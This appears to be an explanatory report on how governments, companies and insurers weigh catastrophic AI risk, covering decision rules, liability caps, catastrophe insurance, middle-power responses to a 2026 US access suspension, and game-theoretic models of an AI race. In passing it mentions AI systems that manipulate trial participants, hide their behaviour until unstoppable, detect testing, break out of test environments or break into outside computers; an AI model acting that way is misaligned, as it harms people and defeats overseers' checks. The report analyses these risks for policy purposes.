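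| Option | AI proves controllable | AI proves uncontrollable | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Pace | 60 | −40 | −40 | 40 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A government using maximin would pause, and one using minimax regret would pace. A government that used expected value and put the chance of uncontrollable AI at 10% would race, because racing scores 80 on average, pacing 50 and pausing 0. If the losses from racing and pacing were ten times larger, racing would average −10 and pacing 14, so a government using expected value would pace, while one using either maximin or minimax regret would pause.

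Maximin is extremely cautious. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. A regulator following maximin would have to reject it. The rule also gives no guidance when the same worst case could happen under every option. If a rival might build uncontrollable AI whatever the government does, racing, pacing and pausing all have the same worst result.

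The precautionary principle has a similar weakness. In its broad form, governments should act against serious threats even when they can't establish the probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that acting and not acting often both carry serious threats. AI might help cure the worst diseases or might destroy humanity, so both building it and banning it could violate the principle. Under a narrower version that Sunstein has defended, regulators should try to eliminate a catastrophic worst case when they can't assign it a reliable probability, but they should still count the cost of the precaution and any new dangers it creates.

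This version works well for precautions with few dangers of their own, such as testing models before release. It can't settle the dispute over racing, because each side fears a different catastrophe. Phillips-Robins also doubts that governments ever choose without probabilities, because an official needs at least a rough probability to decide which threats are plausible enough to count, and could then use it to compare costs and benefits.

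### The value of waiting

If a party can't undo a step, keeping the choice open has value. Suppose that releasing a system would be worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, and that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe. Releasing it now has an expected value of 45, which is better than the 0 from never releasing it. But if a year of testing would reduce the payoff by 5 and reveal for certain whether the system is safe, then testing first and releasing the system only if it is safe has an expected value of 90.

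Even a test that catches half of the dangerous systems makes waiting worth 65. But if nobody learns anything during the year, waiting is worth 40, less than releasing at once. A pause therefore needs a plan for learning something, and the decision must still be open when the pause ends. A rival can take away much of the benefit by releasing its own system during the pause.

Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best when its harms are irreversible. The case for delay is especially strong for publishing a model's weights, because the developer can't recall the copies. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it if something goes wrong, provided that nobody has stolen it and the harm has not already happened.

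### Stated risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm that a party says it will accept. Regulators find thresholds convenient because they can check a design against a fixed number without weighing its benefits each time. The number still has to be lower for greater harms. A 0.01% chance of an accident at a power plant might be tolerable even though the same chance of releasing a deadly new virus is not.

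*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) compares AI against the risk limits that the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed for nuclear power. His upper limit was one death per 10,000 people per year, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. He wanted designers to aim for about a hundredth of the smallest risk everyone faces from natural hazards.

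A 5% chance of human extinction over a century is an average risk of 5 in 10,000 per person per year, five times Starr's upper limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about half that limit, but still far above his design target. Under a limit on individual risk, however, a steady loss of one person in 10,000 every year counts the same as a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies. Engineers therefore also assess societal risk, the probability of a single event that kills many people.

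Khlaaf and Myers West argue that elected representatives and regulators helped set the thresholds for nuclear power, while AI developers are choosing their own. Starr holds that technical experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave the public to decide whether to accept it. Neither Compton's reported limit of three in a million nor a limit that a company wrote into its own safety framework would meet that standard. Khlaaf and Myers West regard extinction from AI as speculative and worry more about unreliable military systems, but their point about who should set the limit applies equally for people who take extinction seriously.

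The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked people with government experience where they would set it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks, and 111 completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. The researchers warn that people who already see AI as an important issue are probably overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, had published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence without a scientific consensus that it is safe.

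About 40% of survey respondents put the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 5% or more, and 26% put it at 10% or more. Respondents were also asked what level of such risk society should tolerate to gain "the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership" (the survey report's wording). 35% set the limit below 1%, and 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

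The main finding of the Institute for Security and Technology's survey was that 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions put the risk at or above their own limit. That is about 34 people out of 111. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the institute's press release for the survey, overstates this result by attributing the view to a majority of national security experts.

The 61% also includes about nine people whose estimate and limit fell in the same range. They might think the risk is slightly too high or just acceptable. Their answers are harder to interpret because the report describes the limit in one place as the most risk society should accept and in a chart caption as an unacceptable level. The clearer result is that 45% of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, while 39% put it in a lower one.

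The survey answers in Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, may already be out of date. Tkeshelashvili points out there that the survey closed just before an OpenAI agent broke into outside computer systems.

### Cost-benefit analysis in government agencies

The White House budget office's Circular A-4 sets out how American agencies should weigh costs and benefits when they write major regulations. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, Phillips-Robins proposed in 2022 adapting this procedure for risks that could kill at least tens of millions of people.

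Agencies would still quantify costs and benefits, including the uncertainty and any fat tails. If the result depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, they would also have to explain in words why the policy made sense, including how the disaster could happen and how the policy would prevent it. This requirement is a safeguard against Pascal's mugging. Non-binding principles would discourage agencies from ignoring a risk just because its probability fell below an arbitrary cutoff. An executive order would require the relevant agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with expert estimates and proposals for reducing them.

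The written explanation leaves room for judgment, and an agency could use it to defend a decision it had already made. Even so, the proposal would be better than no analysis. Phillips-Robins found no public cost-benefit assessment by a regulator that tried to value rules against misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. However, Circular A-4 covers only formal regulations, so a president could fund a race to superintelligence or open talks with China without doing the analysis.

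## Who would bear the loss, and how that changes the choice

An agency following Circular A-4 has to count losses across the whole country. A company deciding whether to release a model has no such duty, and a government has little reason to count losses abroad. So two parties that agree on the probability of a catastrophe and both decide by expected value may still choose differently, because one would bear less of the damage.

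### How limited liability caps a company's loss

Take a company worth $1 trillion that can earn $50 billion by releasing a new model. The model has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, so society's expected loss is $1 trillion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, and if it goes bankrupt, limited liability means that its shareholders don't have to pay the rest. So:

company's expected loss = probability × (the damage or the company's worth, whichever is smaller)

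This comes to at most $10 billion, and the company releases the model. It would do so at any probability below 5%. If the $50 billion were the only benefit, a party that had to bear all the damage would refuse to release the model at any probability above 0.05%. Customers usually gain from a product too, and if they gained $2 trillion from this one, releasing it would also make sense for society. The company would release it whether or not customers gained that much.

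The cap also discourages precautions. A $20 billion safeguard that removed the whole risk would save society an expected $1 trillion but the company only $10 billion, so the company wouldn't buy it. The company also has no financial reason to care whether the damage comes to $1 trillion or $100 trillion.

Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what a court orders. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers are judgment-proof against a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay, while many start-ups would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, was a borderline case. By June 2026 it was worth around $900 billion, based on figures in Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

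Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, was surprised to conclude that a developer's inability to pay for all the harm it causes matters less than other problems, such as the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that benefits rivals as much as the company paying for it. That seems right for a $20 billion accident, but no company could pay for a $100 trillion one. Much of a developer's value also lies in its software and staff, which may be worth little after a disaster.

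Human extinction would kill executives and shareholders too, and this may restrain some of them more than any lawsuit would. But an executive or shareholder who was purely self-interested would count only their own life out of the 8 billion at risk, and would weigh it against a much larger fortune than most people could expect from AI.

### Making companies pay before a catastrophe

Under ordinary American negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer neglected an established precaution. A court might ask whether the company ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have built the system at all. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* for strict liability, which already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. A developer would then pay for the harm its system caused, even if it had been careful.

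Strict liability doesn't remove the cap, and no court would exist to award damages after an extinction. Weil accepts this, and proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In one of the essay's examples, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The company would pay for those injuries and for the risk that a similar system might have hidden its behaviour until it could do far more damage.

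Each near miss has to carry its share of the catastrophe it resembles:

punitive damages per near miss = damage from a catastrophe ÷ number of near misses per catastrophe

If there are 1,000 near misses for every $100 trillion catastrophe, the damages for each near miss are $100 billion, which a $1 trillion company can pay. If there are only 10, the damages for each are $10 trillion, and the company is judgment-proof again. So the proposal works best for dangers that cause many near misses before a catastrophe. An AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it might cause none, and Weil suggests regulators may then have to approve models in advance, as they do drugs.

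Trout raised further objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Judges and juries may struggle to tell which small harms are signs of a much larger risk, so developers would get only a vague idea of what to change.

Trout would have the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a compulsory fee based on the risk they create. In the example above, the fee would be $1 trillion, far more than the company's $50 billion gain, so the company would cancel the release. The government couldn't compensate anyone after an extinction, but the fee would already have affected the company's decision. Someone would still have to estimate the probability, though in this case any estimate above 0.05% would stop the release.

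### What insurers will cover

Compulsory private insurance is a more familiar idea. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would choose and pay these auditors, much as issuers of securities chose their credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer has a stronger reason than such an auditor to be accurate, because it loses its own money if it underestimates the risk.

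But an insurer can also go bankrupt, so its premiums won't reflect losses that exceed its capital. Weil replies that the precautions against insurable losses, such as better security and containment, also make larger disasters less likely. This is plausible for stolen models or agents that break out of their test environments, but less convincing for a system that passes every test because it can tell when it is being tested.

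For larger losses, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes. American nuclear operators have a similar duty under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also caps their liability. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a cap for AI developers too, because it would keep the risk insurable and a company can't pay more than it has anyway. Weil rejects the cap. A cap makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent the disaster.

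*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that investors bear some of the loss through catastrophe bonds like those that cover hurricanes. Investors would put money into a fund, and developers would pay them 10–14% of it each year, with safer developers paying less. If a specified AI disaster happened, the investors would lose their money, which would help pay for the damage. Five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support a fund of $350–500 million.

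The cover available today is smaller still. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In the same article, the head of the AI insurer Testudo said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

| Cover or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's policy for AI errors | Up to $50 million |
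| First AI catastrophe bonds, as estimated by Reti and Weil | $350–500 million |
| The most one company can insure, according to Trout | About $20 billion |
| Yearly cap on the US terrorism insurance programme | $100 billion |
| Cost of Covid-19 to the United States, as cited by Weil | $16 trillion |
| Damage in the worked example | $100 trillion |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly concludes that a loss in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers, and that they could cover almost nothing beyond that.

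Many insurers are also withdrawing from smaller AI risks. Standard forms available since January 2026 let them exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies (National Law Review, *The New AI Coverage Fight*). By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states (Bloomberg Law, *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*). Existing policies almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover several of the most likely forms of AI catastrophe.

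These exclusions also protect insurers from many losses arriving at once, so they don't show that insurers expect a catastrophe. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that the industry could handle one $400 million loss but not thousands of claims from a single provider's error. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in a passage that National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes.

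### Three ways a state can lose

Liability only weakly restrains governments, because they are generally immune from lawsuits and, as Weil notes, officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss. Unlike a company, though, a state can't use bankruptcy to leave others with most of the losses from a catastrophe.

A state could be harmed by an accident anywhere in the world, because an engineered pandemic or an out-of-control AI system would spread beyond the country that caused it. It could also be dominated by whichever country wins the race to build advanced AI. And another government could cut it off from AI that its hospitals, banks and armed forces have come to rely on.

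| Exposure | United States and China | Middle powers |
|---|---|---|
| An accident anywhere | Full loss, but each controls its own projects | Full loss, with no control over either country's projects |
| Domination by the winner | Only if the rival wins | Whoever wins |
| Being cut off | Low for US users of American models; China can lose access to American chips | High for models, cloud services and advanced processors |

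Suppose a superintelligence project has a 5% chance of destroying every country, which each country scores as −100. If the project succeeds, the country that built the system gains 20 and a middle power gains 3. The expected value is 14 for the builder and about −2 for the middle power. Both accept the 5% estimate and decide by expected value, but only the builder wants to continue. The builder would accept a risk of up to about 17%, and the middle power only about 3%.

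How much risk a middle power would accept depends heavily on what it would gain. With reliable access to the winner's AI, it might gain almost as much as the builder and would accept almost as much risk. If the winner used superintelligence to dominate it, the middle power would lose from the project and want it stopped even if there were no risk of an accident.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that the best AI will also produce the fastest improvements in AI, so the leader's advantage can only grow, and it predicts that the leader will end up with something close to domination. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls a middle power's remaining option the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with a superpower and hoping that it respects its ally's sovereignty after it wins. The assumption may be wrong, since Chinese developers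 still release models that are close to the frontier and cheap for anyone to run, which wouldn't happen if one leader had pulled decisively ahead. But a middle power would have little time to respond if the gap started to widen.

### The suspension of access in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, middle powers learned how quickly they could lose access to US AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export-control order, received at 5:21 that afternoon, that barred all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched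 both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost every new release. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but without details, allies could not judge whether the risk justified the order.

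Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the government was worried about cybersecurity at home, chose export controls because they worked quickly, and barely considered the effect on allies. If so, the order is a small example of how who bears the loss can affect a decision, since the officials responsible bore little of the loss it caused abroad.

Leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met in France a few days later. *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, quotes President Macron, who called the order a "wake-up call" about AI's dangers but described the American reaction as "strictly nationalist". A European Commission spokesperson said no solution should discriminate against partners. The leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" a way round such restrictions, according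 to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026).

Other politicians talked mostly about dependence. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, which summarizes a Euronews round-up, includes a warning from the former French interior minister Bruno Retailleau that a country relying on others' technology can be disconnected overnight. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, complained that Britain had put safety ahead of opportunity. These reactions suggest that governments worry more about losing access to AI than about an accident, probably because the loss of access has already happened.

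### What middle powers have tried

Several governments were already trying to reduce their dependence before the suspension. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) describes cooperation on computing capacity and AI security. In April, *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) described a growing effort to build alternatives to American and Chinese systems. On June 3, the European Union published plans to support its own chips and cloud services, and Canada published a national AI strategy the next day (Scott, 2026, *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*).

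The most ambitious idea is for countries to build frontier models together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that countries become dependent if they adopt foreign frontier AI, but may fall behind economically and militarily if they avoid it. It concludes that European and other mid-sized economies could probably pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes an EU-led group that would share the cost and look for cheaper technical approaches.

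The sums committed so far make this look unlikely. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with as much as €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Domestic computing centres don't guarantee independence either. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so the American government could still restrict its supply.

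A successful joint project would protect its members from being cut off, but it would also add another competitor to the race. If the project took fewer safety precautions to catch up, it would increase the risk of the accident that middle powers have most reason to prevent.

Joining an American-led group is cheaper. The EU joined Pax Silica, a US initiative on AI supply chains, in late June, weeks after the suspension. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that countries couldn't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with its own. The letter may never have been sent, but Brookings notes that its wording could cover a group of middle powers as well as a Chinese one. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) makes the broader objection that Europe will become even more dependent on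 American companies if it offers them sites for data centres and closer ties with its industry in exchange for access.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* is the proposal that deals most directly with accidents. Its coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and stop buying their AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, penalties would rise from sanctions to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population.

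The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together have more than a quarter of the world's GDP but only about 9% of its people. They would need India or several other populous countries to join, and many of these countries would find it hard to give up cheap American or Chinese AI.

### How much leverage they have

Europe, Japan and South Korea supply machines, materials and memory chips that the American AI industry can't easily replace. In *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, McElroy (2026) discusses Dutch chipmaking machines and minerals as sources of leverage for a middle-power alliance. Baroness Lloyd, a British minister, told the House of Lords that Britain wanted to provide technologies "that no one else can do without" (Computer Weekly, *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*).

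Threatening to withhold these supplies would be risky. Brookings advises against it and says Washington might respond even to a cautious middle-power coalition by restricting advanced processors or using security relationships as pressure. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. And an embargo would work slowly, because data centres could keep using the chips they already had. It would slow a project five years from completion more than one six months away.

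The coalition proposal acknowledges a similar limit. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close, it may accept even total economic isolation for a chance of complete victory. Middle powers would therefore have to act while many of their voters still considered the danger speculative, and they would pay the costs of a trade dispute immediately.

Middle powers also have to decide what to ask for. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting…* recommends that they secure access to frontier AI and build factories, robots and chips that would remain valuable alongside it. It considers them unlikely to catch up with the United States by developing their own frontier models. But a country that uses its leverage to secure access has less left to bargain for slower AI development, and the threat of losing its AI supply becomes more serious.

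In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the AI Safety Connect forum, suggests a less confrontational use of pooled resources. Middle powers could fund joint security research and help verify any limits that the superpowers accept. Several already work together through a network of AI safety institutes. Research and verification would cost much less than a frontier model, but inspectors would still need permission from Washington and Beijing.

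## Whether fear of a shared disaster stops a race

The United States and China would each suffer the full harm of a global AI disaster, whichever country caused it. Game theorists disagree about whether fear of a large enough disaster would therefore make both countries slow down. One argues that the size of the disaster makes no difference.

### How the disaster cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in May 2026, imagines two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. The country that deploys it first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are:

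leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, I is the cost of building it, and π is the probability that the system does what its makers intend. If it doesn't, a global catastrophe follows, which could be anything from economic collapse to extinction, and each country loses D. S is the follower's share of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero because the leader would dominate its rival.

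The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both formulas, because a country that lets its rival go first escapes none of it. When the country compares leading with following, that loss cancels out. Leading is better whenever:

V > I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

For the leader to expect a gain rather than a loss, AGI has to be worth more than that:

V > [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In this range, a country deploys AGI even though it expects to end up worse off, because it expects coming second to be worse still.

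Suppose AGI costs 1 to build, is worth 10 and has a 70% chance of working as intended. The first country to deploy it gets its full value, but each country would lose 50 in a catastrophe. The leader expects to gain 7 from the prize, lose 15 from the possible catastrophe and spend 1 on building the system, for a total of −9. The follower expects −15. Each country therefore tries to deploy first, though both would get 0 if neither did. Leading is better than following once AGI is worth more than about 1.4, but it is better than neither country deploying only above about 22.9. The suicide region is the range between these two thresholds. A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until AGI was worth 44.3.

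If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, leading would score −144 and following −150. Leading would still be better by 6, so the first threshold would stay at 1.4, but the break-even threshold would rise to about 216. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the suicide region larger. Tan also says the region exists only if the catastrophe exceeds a minimum size, but this doesn't follow from the formulas. When the winner takes everything, the region exists for any D above zero.

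In *Nuclear fallacy*, a plain-language version of the argument published by the Lowy Institute, Tan writes that both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that does not attack can expect to survive.

### Why the most worried might race hardest

The catastrophe no longer cancels out if a country thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. If the winner takes everything, leading is then better than following by:

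π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose a country thinks its own system has a 70% chance of working as intended and its rival's has a 60% chance. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 50, the saviour premium is 5, and the advantage of leading rises from 6 to 11. The country would rather lead even if AGI were worth nothing to it, because it would expect a payoff of −16 from leading and −20 from following.

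The people most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk as company heads who have justified racing this way. When two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

The premium can also be negative. A country that gave its own system a 60% chance and its rival's 70% would be indifferent between leading and following in this example. But few governments are likely to give a rival's system better odds than their own.

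### What would end the race in Tan's model

A penalty that only the leader can suffer doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D for an unsafe system, or 100 in the example, would make the leader wait as long as the planner would. The leader would have to hand over the money before deployment. Tan accepts that no company or country could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller sum would still help.

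In the example, a much smaller penalty of 20 is enough to remove the advantage of leading, because a 30% chance of losing 20 offsets the gain of 6. The sum needed to stop deployment at a given moment depends on the value of the prize and the chance of failure, not on the size of the catastrophe. A national regulator could perhaps collect such a deposit from a company, but no authority could make the United States or China pay one.

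Tan's other proposal is to share the prize. The follower's share would have to be at least:

S = (1 − π)D ÷ [I + 2(1 − π)D]

This comes to 48% in the example. Tan suggests a treaty modelled on the "windfall clause", an earlier proposal for redistributing the profits from advanced AI. But a country able to dominate its rival would also be able to break the treaty, so the rival would have little reason to believe a promise to share.

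Inspections could calm the race while both countries were years away from AGI, because each could see that it had time to work on safety. But when AGI was close, inspections might reveal that one country was about to win and push the other into deploying an unfinished system. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing.

Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster, or "Chernobyl moment", would make governments more cautious, as some people expect. If an AI system cut off power to hospitals, and both governments concluded that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, D would rise but still cancel out. If each government also thought its own system was safer, the saviour premium would rise and the race would speed up. Tan allows that an accident might help if it led governments to adopt penalties or prize-sharing.

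An accident could also lower π by showing that AI is less reliable than governments had believed. But in the example, π would have to fall from 70% to 10% before leading lost its advantage. An accident might do more to slow a race by convincing each government that the other had become more cautious. Tan's comparison can't account for this because it assumes the rival will deploy.

### When a worse disaster brings restraint

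*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, reaches a different result. In its model, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by putting less effort into safety. One of them is certain to build it, and the first to do so receives a payoff of A while the other receives B.

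If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of misuse, loss of control or war. The table shows the payoffs when A is 10, B is 0 and x is 20%.

| Choices | c = 2 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop at the normal pace | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
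| The first country accelerates alone | 6, 0 | 3, −3 |
| The second country accelerates alone | 0, 6 | −3, 3 |
| Both accelerate | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

Accelerating alone increases a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 3 here. If c is less than 3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is more than 3, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint can hold.

A worse disaster also reduces how much the countries need to trust each other. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back too is above 3 ÷ c. This threshold is 60% when c is 5 and 15% when c is 20.

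A smaller winner's advantage (A − B) has a similar effect. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries sabotage each other. It finds that cooperation could become possible when the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on the risk. If the United States thinks c is 5 and China thinks it is 2, China will accelerate whatever the United States does, and the United States will then accelerate too. Even when both countries fear the disaster enough, each needs a way to check what the other is doing.

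In another version of the model, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and the countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. Mutual restraint can then survive even when c is 2, if developing at the normal pace earns more than accelerating alone. The extra earnings have to be more than about 0.11 a round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and more than 1 if the chance is 50%. So restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Developing at the normal pace may not earn more, though, since customers often want the most capable model.

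Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumption behind racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and derive their coordination game from it. They argue that such an advantage would require AI to improve extremely fast around the time it reached superintelligence, because slower progress would let rivals catch up or interfere. Such fast progress would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system. In Tan's terms, a high V would tend to come with a low π.

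They also think a country can't protect its lead without provoking an attack. If spies can steal its research, its rivals will keep pace, and if they can't, its rivals have a stronger reason to attack the project before it is finished. The country might avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no need to race against them. The project would be difficult to hide because it would need enormous data centres. The rivals might also hold off if they thought they could win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety.

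Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about a treaty because these dangers are so large. If both countries strongly prefer mutual restraint, inspections only have to make cheating unlikely enough for each to keep trusting the other. Arms-control inspections often fail because they would expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect, since its data centres would be visible from outside and could be kept separate from other military computing. They accept that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

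### Whether holding back lowers the risk

In the model from Abraham and colleagues, as in Tan's, c cancels out if the rival has already accelerated. A country then incurs c whatever it does, so it should accelerate too. Tan says the results differ because Abraham and colleagues look at the choice before a race begins, when a country can still hope that its rival will hold back.

In both models, fear of a catastrophe restrains a country by:

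D × (probability of catastrophe if it goes ahead − probability if it holds back)

The table applies this to Tan's example, in which each country loses 50 if a catastrophe happens. It assumes that a country that deploys now is sure to be first.

| If the country waits, its rival will | Risk if the country deploys | Risk if it waits | Effect of the catastrophe on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy an equally safe system | 30% | 30% | None |
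| Deploy a less safe system | 30% | 40% | 5 in favour of deploying |
| Have an even chance of deploying an equally safe system | 30% | 15% | 7.5 in favour of waiting |
| Wait as well | 30% | 0% | 15 in favour of waiting |

In Tan's example, deploying is worth 6 apart from the catastrophe. A country should therefore deploy if its rival is certain to, but wait if it sees more than a 40% chance that its rival will wait too. If the loss from the catastrophe were 500, that threshold would be 4%. So the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal unless the rival is certain to deploy. Nobody deploying is also an equilibrium, because a country that deployed alone would go from 0 to −9.

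Waiting together can also be worth more than 0. Tan assumes that a system becomes safer with more research, according to:

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

Here τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research works. If three years of research had brought π to 70%, another three would bring it to 91%. The leader would then expect a gain of 3.6 instead of a loss of 9. Tan's model includes this improvement, but Tan compares leading and following at a single moment, so the improvement doesn't affect that choice.

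The number of rivals also matters. In the example, waiting makes sense for a company with one rival that has an even chance of deploying. With four such rivals deciding independently, the chance that at least one deploys is 94%, and the company should go ahead. Tan's assumption therefore fits a single company in a crowded market better than it fits a government that can hold back all of its own companies at once.

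Some evidence suggests that one party's choice affects the others. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Miles Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. If so, a company that keeps its safeguards gives its competitors less reason to drop theirs.

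Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly argue that if the United States races, it may convince China that it has to race as well. They cite research from 2025 that found no sign of a race to AGI in China's public statements or spending, and Rendall and colleagues still held that view in October 2026. But even if China isn't racing now, it might not hold back just because the United States did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that will race whatever happens. They disagree with Tan about how often a country faces such a rival.

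### Whether the winner takes everything

The case for racing also depends on how much the winner gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs they think supporters of racing have in mind and change them in three steps. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
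| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A catastrophe here means any event that kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm. Making AI follow its owners' intentions would not remove the dangers of misuse or war. If racing doubled the speed of progress, safety researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaced it.

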